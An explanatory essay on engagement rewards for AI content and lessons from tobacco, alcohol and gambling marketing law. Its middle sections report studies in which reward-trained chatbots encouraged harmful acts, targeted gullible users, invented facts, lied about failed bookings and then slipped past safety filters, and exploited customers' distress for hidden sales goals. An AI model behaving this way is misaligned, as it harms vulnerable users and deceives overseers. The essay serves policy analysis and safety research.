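# What controls on tobacco, gambling and alcohol marketing teach about AI content optimized for engagement

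## Background: engagement rewards and the kinds of marketing restriction

Many AI systems learn from their users' reactions. A company can record whether a user clicked, approved, replied, stayed or came back, and turn that record into an engagement reward, a number it trains the system to increase. Engagement-optimized AI content is text, images, video or conversation from an AI system that a company has trained, selected or ranked using an engagement reward.

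AI content that holds users' attention can sometimes also cause harm. Promotion of harmful behavior means output that encourages acts likely to hurt the user or someone else, such as drug use, reckless gambling or self-harm. Governments have faced a similar problem with cigarettes, alcohol and betting. They have restricted how companies promote these products for half a century, and some restrictions worked much better than others. This history offers lessons for AI, but chatbots differ from cigarette brands in ways that affect which lessons apply.

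### How a system comes to be optimized for engagement

Suppose a model writes short posts for a running club's page. Asked for a post about training for a first marathon, it writes two drafts. In the cautious draft, it advises readers to add distance slowly and rest a sore knee. In the defiant one, it claims that real runners push through pain. Several procedures could make defiant posts more common on the page, even if nobody wants bad advice.

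One way to optimize AI content for engagement is to train the model on user approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the basic process. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process rates them using a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. For that update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

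Most users never press a feedback button, so a company may train a second model to predict the reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which about one message in a thousand receives. From a million labeled examples they built a reward model, a program that estimates the probability that a given reply will earn a heart, and trained the chatbot to write replies with high estimates. The training also rewarded helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Anyone writing a rule against "training on engagement" would have to decide whether it covers any weight at all or only a large one, and which signals count as engagement. Han and colleagues mention two alternatives to hearts, which are whether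 the user continues the conversation and whether the user returns the next day.

A company can also let an audience choose between drafts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two social media posts about the same news article. Twenty simulated readers, each a language model playing a different person, commented on the posts and picked one. The researchers trained the model on the post that most readers picked and discarded the other. In most of their tests, this training also raised the rate of harmful output. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments, which gave it some information about why a post had won. If 13 of 20 readers preferred the defiant marathon post, the running club's model would be trained on that post, and after a thousand such choices defiance could become its usual style.

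The reward can come from the behavior of a real audience. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model for a Meta tool that offers advertisers alternative wordings of their ads. Advertisers had long tested several texts with the same image, so the researchers could pair those texts and mark the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as better. They trained a reward model on these pairs, without having to specify what makes an ad good, and used it to train the writing model.

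An engagement reward can also be computed without a live audience. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user trained on logs from a short-video platform. The research team includes staff of ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. The simulated user's predicted ratings were the reward for training a second model, before any real person saw that model's output. The second model recommended items rather than writing them, but the same method could train a model that writes content. A legal definition limited to live users' clicks would not cover this kind of training.

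Ranking by predicted clicks works differently, because it leaves the writer alone and decides what people see. The social network X (2026) describes the method in the notes to its published code. For each post that might appear in a user's main feed, a model predicts the probability of 15 actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

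score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, list the main weights in X's 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. Suppose the cautious marathon post has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.195. The defiant post has a 6% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 3% of a reply, since people argue with it. Its score is 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.455, so it ranks higher although fewer people like it. According to Li and Gao, X reduced the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. With that change alone, the scores become 0.11 and 0.20, and the defiant post still ranks higher.

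Outsiders can seldom check these sums in full. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of X's recommendation code, which gathers about 1,700 candidate posts before ranking them. They listed 13 places where the code depends on models, services or settings that X had not released.

These procedures can also combine. If the club's manager keeps the posts that spread furthest and trains the model on them, X's ranking formula becomes part of the model's reward, whether or not anyone at X knows the posts come from an AI.

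### Feeds, conversations and paid advertisements

AI-written posts in a feed are the kind of AI content most like ordinary media content. An outside author or account produces them, the platform ranks them, and many people see the same post. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, a company that makes detection software, that 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI generation. Harm depends on exposure, meaning how much promotion a person or group actually sees, rather than on how much anyone produces or pays for. One post at the top of a million feeds creates far more exposure than ten thousand posts that the platform ranks too low for most people to see.

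Conversation with a chatbot is private, and the text is different for every user. The most intense form involves an AI companion, a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) write that products such as Replika and Character.AI typically have a stable personality, express affection, remember personal details and sometimes send unprompted messages. They add that people increasingly use general-purpose chatbots for company too, so a rule based only on a product's intended purpose will miss some of this use. Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules on companion chatbots between August and November 2025.

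Paid advertisements inside chatbots are newer still. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a plan in January to place clearly labeled advertisements below the chatbot's answers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the American test began on February 9, and by August 11 the advertisements had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The company selects advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to advertisements.

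OpenAI also states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimize for time spent in the product. An answer free of advertisers' influence can still come from a model that learned from users' approval, so the labeled advertisement and the conversation above it need separate treatment.

### What a marketing restriction can restrict

Restrictions on channel and time ban advertising in certain media or at certain hours. France bans alcohol advertising on television and in cinemas, and allows it on the radio only until 17:00 on most weekdays and until 07:00 on Wednesdays, when many French children have traditionally had no school. EUCAM, a European center that monitors alcohol marketing, reports these details in its summary of a 2025 webinar on national bans.

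An audience restriction protects particular people. France allows alcohol advertisements in newspapers and magazines for adults, and ChatGPT shows no advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or who OpenAI predicts are. These restrictions usually go by age because it is easy to write into law. Higher-risk users are a wider group, made up of people whom promotion is more likely than average to harm because of age, addiction, illness or circumstance. Fraser and colleagues stress that the same person can be more vulnerable at one time than at another.

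Content restrictions govern what a promotion may say or show. In France, an alcohol advertisement may describe the quality and characteristics of the drink but may not feature parties or celebrities. Required warnings add a message to the promotion. The same French advertisement must carry a warning that alcohol abuse is dangerous and that people should drink in moderation.

Rules on inducements and direct contact restrict marketing at the moment of use. An inducement is an offer that rewards immediate use, such as a free bet or a sign-up bonus. According to EUCAM's summary, Turkey's 2013 alcohol law prohibits discounts and giveaways as well as advertising. Direct contact means emails, text messages or phone notifications sent to a named customer. An AI companion that messages a user first to ask why they have been away is doing something similar to direct contact.

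A law can use one of these tools or many. A partial restriction closes some channels, times, audiences or formats and leaves others open. A comprehensive restriction closes nearly all channels of promotion, including sponsorship and indirect forms. The main laws span both kinds:

| Year | Place | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | United States | Cigarette advertising leaves television and radio; print and billboards stay open |
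| 1975 | Norway | Total ban on alcohol advertising |
| 1991 | France | The Loi Évin confines alcohol advertising to listed media and bans tobacco advertising |
| 2003 | International | The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force from 2005, commits its members to comprehensive bans on tobacco promotion, as far as their constitutions allow |
| 2018 | Italy | Ban on nearly all gambling advertising, extending to sponsorship from 2019 |
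| 2018 | Lithuania | Total ban on alcohol advertising |

The wording of a marketing law determines whether it covers media invented later. Norway's law defines alcohol advertising as "mass communication for marketing purposes", so it covered social media without an amendment. France's Loi Évin lists the media that alcohol companies may use and bans advertising in all others, so the industry had to lobby for online advertising, which France allowed in 2009. Both laws restrict new media by default. The American approach lists the banned media and leaves the rest open, which encourages substitution, where promotion or users move to whatever a restriction doesn't cover.

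Companies can set their own marketing restrictions. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) disallow advertisements for alcohol, tobacco and gambling, and keep all advertisements out of conversations that show emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI can change that list at any time.

### When the product is also the promotion

A cigarette advertisement is separate from the cigarette, so a government can ban the advertising, leave the product on sale, and use taxes and age limits to deal with the smoking itself. An AI's output can be both the product and the advertisement. When an AI companion replies to a lonely user, the reply is the service the user came for and also what persuades the user to stay for another hour, so an advertising ban has nothing separate to remove.

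How much this matters depends on the setting. Existing advertising law fits the labeled box under a ChatGPT answer fairly well, because the box has an advertiser, a payment and a product sold elsewhere. It fits the defiant marathon post less well. The post promotes running on an injured knee, but nobody paid for it and it advertises no product; the platform earns money from the attention. Even the idea of a marketing channel doesn't apply to a private conversation, because closing the channel would mean closing the product.

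Promotion is harder to separate from the product in a chatbot than in tobacco, but the difference is one of degree. A betting app also mixes the two when it shows a bonus offer during a match, which makes gambling a closer precedent for chatbots than tobacco is. Some parts of a chatbot can still be removed. A company can turn off unprompted messages, or take the engagement reward out of training, and still have a chatbot to offer.

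### Reading the numbers

Studies of harmful output often report relative change, which is the increase divided by the starting rate. Absolute change is the difference between the two rates. If harmful advice rises from 2 in every 1,000 replies to 3, the relative increase is 50% and the absolute increase is 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying the absolute increase by the number of replies gives the number of extra harmful replies.

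Research on gambling and drinking often uses odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose that 20 of 100 people who saw many betting advertisements placed a bet, compared with 10 of 100 who saw few. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, in the heavily exposed group and 10/90, or about 0.11, in the other. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, although the heavily exposed group was only twice as likely to bet. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when an event is rare, but it exaggerates the difference between groups when the event is common.

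Neither measure shows that the advertisements caused the betting, since keen gamblers may watch more sport. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a difference in exposure that the people studied did not choose, such as one created by a new law or a broadcasting schedule. For example, two channels might divide a tournament's matches by lot, with only one channel carrying betting advertisements. If 60 in every 1,000 viewers bet during matches with advertisements and 50 in every 1,000 bet during matches without, the difference of 10 is a fair estimate of the advertisements' effect. The estimate would be much less reliable if the channel with advertisements had picked the most exciting matches.

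Habits change over time with or without new laws, so a law's effect can be estimated with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted the law with the change in places that did not. Suppose yearly drinking falls from 10 liters of alcohol per person to 8 in a country that bans advertising, and from 10 to 9 in a neighbor that does not. The estimated effect of the ban is a drop of 1 liter, not 2. This estimate assumes that drinking would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the ban, and an alcohol tax rise in only one of them that year would break that assumption.

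AI companies can often get better evidence than this. A government can rarely apply a law to a random half of its citizens, but Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers to one of two ad-writing models, and Han and colleagues ran a similar experiment on versions of Meta's chatbot. Random assignment removes most of the doubt about cause. But the company still chooses which outcomes to measure, and the main ones in those two experiments were clicks and hearts.

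## Testing whether an engagement reward causes harmful output

Restricting an engagement reward will reduce harm only if the reward causes some of it. A chatbot that tells a gambler to keep playing may have learned this from users' approval or from the internet text in its early training. In the second case, banning the reward would leave the bad advice in place. Researchers can separate the two causes by training a model on the reward, keeping everything else the same, and counting harmful outputs before and after. Several teams have run versions of this test, mostly with small models and simulated users.

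### Rewarding the more popular post

El and Zou released their experiment in October 2025 under the title *Moloch's Bargain*, their name for competitive success that reduces safety. They began with two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both are small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) each.

The models wrote posts about 1,024 news articles and were instructed to win as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the 20 simulated readers. Each reader had a short biography. The two biographies that El and Zou print describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou call the version of the training that included the readers' comments "text feedback".

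Each trained model then wrote posts about 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked them. It checked whether each post encouraged or glamorized unsafe, harmful or illegal acts, such as violence, trespassing or dangerous stunts. Separately, it checked for numbers that were not in the article, which El and Zou count as disinformation.

In the abstract of their 2026 paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, El and Zou report a 7.5% engagement boost on social media, alongside 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior. All three figures come from Qwen trained with text feedback. The engagement figure comes from simulated readers who compared posts from the trained and untrained models side by side. They preferred the trained model's post 57.5% of the time, which is 7.5 percentage points above an even split. The figure does not mean that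 posts received 7.5% more likes, clicks or time.

The 16.3% is a relative change, from 1.60% of posts to 1.86%. The percentages in the detailed results are spaced about one in 1,024 apart, which implies that GPT-4o scored one post per article. In that case, about 16 posts encouraged harm before training and 19 did afterward. GPT-4o checked the posts three times and counted 15, 20 and 14 harmful posts from the untrained model, a wider spread than the increase of about three posts after training. Even with a perfectly consistent checker, two batches of this size from the same model would differ by six or more harmful posts about a third of the time by chance.

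The disinformation result is much firmer, since the number of such posts rose from 17 to 49, but it measures false claims rather than encouragement of dangerous behavior. In El and Zou's example, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

The abstract leaves out Llama's social media results and a second experiment, in which the simulated readers were described only by age, sex, education level, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The table gives the text feedback results for both models and both audiences, with El and Zou's percentages converted to posts per 1,024.

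| Model and simulated audience | Win rate against untrained model | Posts encouraging harm, before and after | Posts with invented numbers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 57.5% | 16 → 19 | 17 → 49 |
| Llama, biographies | 52.4% | 10 → 14 | 80 → 57 |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 55.7% | 18 → 17 | 28 → 49 |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 55.8% | 13 → 14 | 60 → 58 |

Llama's harmful encouragement rose by 39.8% with the first audience, a larger relative increase than Qwen's, while its disinformation fell by 28.9%. With the demographic audience, both models still learned to win, but harmful encouragement barely changed, falling by 5.7% on average across both models and both training methods. El and Zou acknowledge that this result depends on how they specify the audience. The "before" columns give another sign of noise. The untrained Qwen model had not learned from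 either audience, so its rate of invented numbers should be about the same in both experiments, but it was 17 in one and 28 in the other.

The checker also missed some harmful posts. When El and Zou compared it with human labels on 20 posts, it identified only six of the ten that people considered harmful encouragement, its worst result on any of the five questions. The true rates may therefore be higher than those in the table, and the true change could be larger or smaller.

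El and Zou did test one result on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama model and one from the trained model. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% the simulated customers had predicted. This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict which sales pitch people will prefer. But El and Zou showed participants no social media posts and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so the test provides no evidence about harmful encouragement.

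Harmful output rose in nine of the ten cases that El and Zou count across sales, elections and social media. This pattern is more convincing than any single percentage, and it supports the general claim that training for popularity can make a model less honest. The experiment provides almost no evidence about the promotion of harmful behavior in particular, because news posts offer few occasions to encourage drug use or gambling and the counts were bound to be small.

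El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but extra training can weaken a model's earlier safety training whatever the material. A third model, trained for just as long on randomly chosen posts, would have shown how much of the change came from the readers' preferences.

### Rewarding the thumbs-up

Conversation gives a model many more chances to encourage harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up clicks and found much larger effects. Their main model was Llama-3-8B, which Meta had already safety-trained. In each round, the chatbot talked with thousands of simulated users, played by another language model that rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers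 trained the chatbot toward the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

Two of their settings concern harmful behavior. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking, smoking or violence and wanted permission to continue. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of stealing medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and called the theft a temporary loan. In the advice setting, users had not yet decided whether to try something risky. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterward, and the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the advice setting is unrealistic.

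Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. In a third setting, where users could not see that a booking had failed, the chatbot learned to tell them it had succeeded.

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, but not all real people would. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the simulation so that most users gave higher ratings to sound advice and only a minority, whom they call "gameable", still rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot received short notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and to give the other 98% appropriate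 advice. This earned the highest possible reward because each group received the responses it rated highly.

The researchers also tested cues less obvious than the word "gullible". In one version, half the users were gameable and liked red, while the other half liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit this difference faster than it had learned to exploit gullibility. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by how they responded. In that version, 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, as did 20% of conversations with other users.

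Targeting makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of a service's users are gameable and an inspector draws 1,000 conversations at random, about 20 will involve those users. The other 980 will look fine, so the average will look nearly fine too. Standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxic language also failed to detect the harm. With 2% of users gameable, the trained chatbot's scores matched the original model's.

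Williams and colleagues also tried two common remedies. The first was to add safety examples to the training data, in the form of conversations labeled to show acceptable and unacceptable replies. Harmful behavior in the therapy setting fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Scores on the standard tests still improved, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

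The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before training. This helped in some settings, but no version of the filter was best in all of them. Some harmful behavior survived because the chatbot could learn it from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to avoid admitting the error by talking users out of traveling, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter often missed this.

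### Controlled tests, newer models and real users

A more recent experiment includes the third model missing from El and Zou's design. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to be an empathetic listener, using the simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied only the share of such users, setting it at zero, 12%, 24.6% (the default in the published training method they used) and 50%.

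The researchers tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers of the forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of these at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. After training with no validation-seekers, the figure stayed between 34% and 36%. It rose by three to four percentage points for every ten points added to the share of validation-seekers. The length and method of training were the same throughout, so the difference comes from what the users rewarded.

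Their result also changes the lesson about targeting, because the model became more lenient with everyone when it was not shown what each user wanted. Reassurance of at-fault posters rose by 11 points even when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they did not. When Zhang and colleagues stated the user's wish openly during training, the model reassured at least 96% of validation-seekers, at fault or not, and became stricter with other users. An engagement reward can therefore do harm by leading a chatbot to single people out, which is more likely if it remembers past conversations, or to lower its standards for everyone, which is more likely if it does not.

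Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained Qwen models to argue historical criminal cases before a simulated juror, rewarding them for changing the juror's belief. This differs from rewarding engagement, but both reward a model for influencing an audience by whatever means work. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented facts. Against a skeptical juror, invented facts rose from about one per case to more than six. Telling the model which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Penalizing each unacceptable tactic cut the use of such tactics by more than half but also made the model less persuasive.

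None of these training experiments used a model near today's frontier. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but it gave each one a hidden sales goal in its instructions and did no reward training. In one case, an airline's chatbot had to steer customers toward a $150 voucher and away from a $420 refund. Of 15 models, 14 pushed the company's choice, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble as an argument for it. Most models can already exploit a weakness that a user mentions, so a reward would only have to make that behavior more common. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most about 2% of replies, so a capable model need not behave this way. The experiment did not test whether that model would still resist after thousands of rounds of reward training.

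The best evidence from real users concerns the reward signal itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. It looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as confirming that the user was the victim of a conspiracy. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. Training a model on those ratings would push it toward such replies, as happened with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

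Unlike the simulations, Sharma and colleagues' data do not show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply, and people who seek confirmation of a conspiracy may press the button more often. The researchers did compare several replies to the same invented prompt, using a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, of the kind Anthropic-style training might use. The model sometimes scored a riskier reply above a safer one.

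Experiments with people also found that users approve of flattery, but one found that it didn't lengthen conversations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, and that users preferred this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a very flattering one 4.47, yet they exchanged slightly more messages with the objective chatbot (3.57 per discussion, against 3.28). A reward for approval would therefore have favored flattery in that study, while a reward for conversation length would not. Short assigned discussions are weak evidence of whether users would return the next day, but the result is a good reason to test each engagement reward separately.

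### How much simulated users can prove

Most of this research used simulated users, so its results may not hold for people. A language model may favor a post because it resembles the model's own writing, as El and Zou acknowledge. Real readers also have knowledge that the simulation lacks, and they may respond badly to a post if they spot an invented number. This limitation is more serious in the therapy experiment, because the researchers instructed some of the simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, and a system trained to please those users would be expected to provide it.

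El and Zou reply mainly by pointing to the test of sales pitches on people, but that test covers only the half of the argument that concerns popularity. They add that AI agents may soon do much of people's shopping, in which case a simulated customer would resemble the real one. That may prove right about shopping, but it does not apply to a lonely person talking to an AI companion.

Williams and colleagues have a better reply. They aimed to show that harmful behavior can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does, so the simulation does not have to represent most users accurately. The result applies if even 2% of real users reward bad advice and the chatbot can identify them. Williams and colleagues also argue that testing on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' approval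 taught models to mislead the evaluators. Chatbots usually have no information about paid evaluators but a good deal about their users, so users should be easier to exploit.

This reply refutes the claim that the simulations are worthless. They are good evidence that if some users reward harmful advice, ordinary training will teach a model to give it, often despite earlier safety training. They provide no evidence about how many users reward such advice, or how often products now on sale give it. The Claude data suggest that some real users do reward it, but don't provide a number to use in the simulations.

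A company that already collects thumbs-up clicks can train a model on them and test it privately, using prompts written to resemble users in trouble. This would also reduce the ethical problem, because the reward would be real but no vulnerable person would have to talk to the model. Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows that a company can collect the necessary data at scale. A published test that combined real feedback with a careful count of harmful advice would be more conclusive than another simulation.

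### What to require before calling a reward harmful

A regulator who wants to restrict a particular reward, or a developer who wants to defend one, should first compare the model trained with that reward to a control. The control should have the same starting point, data and amount of training, but with the engagement reward removed or assigned at random. Comparing the finished product with an untrained model leaves too many other explanations for any difference in harm. It is also better to test several strengths of the reward, because if harm rises steadily as the weight on hearts goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.3, the rise is hard to attribute to anything else.

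The training has to be repeated as well as the scoring. El and Zou's three readings measure how much the checker varies, but not how much a second round of training would have changed the result. Zhang and colleagues did repeat their training. With 24.6% validation-seekers, reassurance of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty rose by 13 points in one run and by 6 in another, although only the random starting conditions differed. A company that trained once could have reported either figure in good faith. If it trained ten times, it could have chosen which result to report, so it should write down the test and the standard for failure beforehand. Zhang and colleagues did so, and when they checked two models that other teams had released, they had to report that their prediction held for only one.

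Researchers should report results as counts, along with the number of outputs examined, because "16.3% more" can mean a difference of three posts. People should check a sample of the automatic scores, including those for outputs the checker passed, since a checker that misses four harmful posts in ten could hide a real increase. The outputs should also come from situations where the harm could occur, so a test for gambling encouragement needs conversations about gambling.

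An average over all users is not enough, given the result with 2% of them. The test could also use matched pairs of messages, as Jiang and colleagues did with their sales chatbots. The messages in each pair differ by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" versus "Money is not an issue for me right now." Suppose a model trained without the engagement reward gives harmful advice to 4% of users short of money and 2% of the rest, and the reward raises these rates to 9% and 3%. The reward added five points for the first group and one for the second, so four points are due to targeting. The test should cover other differences too, including ones that seem irrelevant, because a chatbot can learn to use something as arbitrary as a favorite color. It should also allow several turns of conversation, since some users reveal these differences only in their replies.

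Good scores on general safety tests should not count as a defense. The harmful models in the therapy experiment passed such tests, and so did Zhang and colleagues' over-lenient models. Adding safety examples or a filter should not be enough to answer a failed test either. The company should rerun the whole test and look for new problems as well as the original one, because the booking chatbot replaced its lies with something harder to spot.

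Evidence about the model's output doesn't show how that output affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a design that a regulator could adapt. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants change their beliefs and choices when something real is at stake. Both measurements matter because a model may use manipulative tactics often without changing what people believe or choose. The experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

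A regulator does not always need to wait for evidence of how the output affects people. If a controlled and repeated test shows that a reward makes a chatbot encourage relapse in people who say they are addicted, that is reason enough to call the reward harmful. For milder output, such as excessive reassurance, the regulator should also have evidence of the effect on people. The company has the logs and the models, so it should have to run these tests, and an outside body should be able to rerun them.

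## Estimating what less exposure achieves

A controlled test can show that an engagement reward makes a chatbot encourage gambling, but not how many people gamble more as a result, so it can't predict how much good a restriction would do. That prediction requires estimates of how much exposure the restriction removes and how much behavior changes when exposure falls. For alcohol, researchers have argued about the second estimate for decades.

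Public Health Scotland's *Rapid review of evidence about alcohol marketing and advertising* (2025) covers 65 publications and explains part of the disagreement. The evidence that people who see more promotion drink more is larger and better than the evidence that restricting promotion reduces drinking. Supporters of bans mostly cite the first kind of evidence, and opponents reply that people see more promotion because they drink more.

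### The case that advertising only moves drinkers between brands

*Alcohol Advertising* (Snowdon, 2023), written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, makes the opponents' case. Snowdon argues that in a mature market, most people who are going to drink already do. A brewer's advertisements can pay for themselves by winning customers from other brewers, even if nobody drinks more. Snowdon offers this as the answer to the usual question of why companies would spend so much on advertising if it doesn't increase drinking.

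Spending figures fit this account. In the United States, spending on alcohol advertising rose by nearly 400% in real terms between 1971 and 2012, while consumption per person changed little. In Britain, advertising spending fell by 10.8% between 1991 and 2001, while drinking rose by 15.8%. Nearly all of that rise was in wine, which companies tend to advertise less than beer and spirits. Almost all studies that adjust for prices and incomes have also found that total sales do not follow advertising spending.

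Snowdon's criticism of the exposure studies is stronger still. Many of them ask people how many advertisements they remember and how much they drink, but drinkers are more likely to notice and remember a beer advertisement. Estimating exposure from the programs people watch avoids relying on memory, but companies advertise during programs that heavy drinkers already like. One study that tried to correct for this targeting found that advertising had at most a small influence on young people's drinking.

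Experiments avoid both problems, but their results are mixed. Snowdon counts seven randomized trials, in which researchers typically showed students alcohol advertisements and measured how much they then drank. Three found no effect, one found an increase, two had mixed results, and one found an increase only among heavier drinkers. Stautz, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Immediate effects of alcohol marketing communications and media portrayals*, concluded from the same trials that advertisements may cause a small immediate rise in drinking. Snowdon says even this overstates the evidence. Even if advertising increases drinking, a ban could fail to reduce it, because companies can cut prices or promote their drinks in other ways.

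The argument from spending is the weakest part of this case. It relies on what happens when companies advertise somewhat more or less in a country already full of advertisements, which is poor evidence about removing nearly all of them. Evidence from the advertising industry also counts against the claim that advertising cannot enlarge a mature market. Public Health Scotland describes a review of 40 publications from two British advertising trade bodies. The publications reported campaigns that had recruited new drinkers and created new occasions for drinking. Trade bodies have a reason to publicize successes, so these campaigns may not be typical, but they show that some advertising does more than move customers between brands.

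### What happened after alcohol advertising bans

The most direct evidence comes from places that banned the advertisements. *Restricting or banning alcohol advertising to reduce alcohol consumption* (Siegfried, Pienaar and colleagues, 2014), a review for Cochrane, an organization known for strict reviews of medical evidence, found four usable studies. One was a 90-minute experiment in which 80 young Dutch men watched a film and commercials, and those who saw alcohol commercials drank more. The other three followed sales in Canadian provinces, two that had introduced a ban and one that had lifted one. When the reviewers combined the results from the two provinces that introduced bans, beer drinking appeared to rise afterward, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall.

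Siegfried and colleagues rated all of this evidence very low in quality and recommended neither for nor against bans. Snowdon's conclusion cites the review as finding no robust evidence in favor of bans, but omits that it found none against them either. The reviewers also advised any government planning a ban to introduce it as part of a research program, and few governments have done so.

Norway's total ban on alcohol advertising took effect on July 1, 1975, and covers drinks stronger than 2.5% alcohol. *The alcohol advertising ban in Norway* (Rossow, 2021) estimates that the ban reduced recorded alcohol sales per person by 7.4%, based on data from 1960 to 2006 and adjusting for wages and alcohol prices. The figure comes from a logarithmic model, and converting it exactly gives 7.1%. The margin of error is about 3% to 11%.

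This drop isn't visible in the raw figures, because sales kept rising for several years after the ban. Rossow's estimate is a shortfall against the growth the model predicts without the ban. The model uses year-to-year changes and treats the ban as half in force in 1975 and fully in force from 1976, so the estimate depends mainly on sales growth in those two years. The model also assumes that the effect lasted, and it has no comparison country. Anything other than prices and wages that slowed Norwegian sales in 1975 or 1976 would look like an effect of the ban.

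Rossow calls the conclusion tentative and gives reasons why the true effect could be smaller or larger. About a fifth of Norwegian drinking went unrecorded, much of it presumably homemade, and the ban may not have affected that part. But Norwegian radio and television carried no advertising in 1975, so the ban had relatively little to remove. A full ban in a country with heavy alcohol marketing might achieve more.

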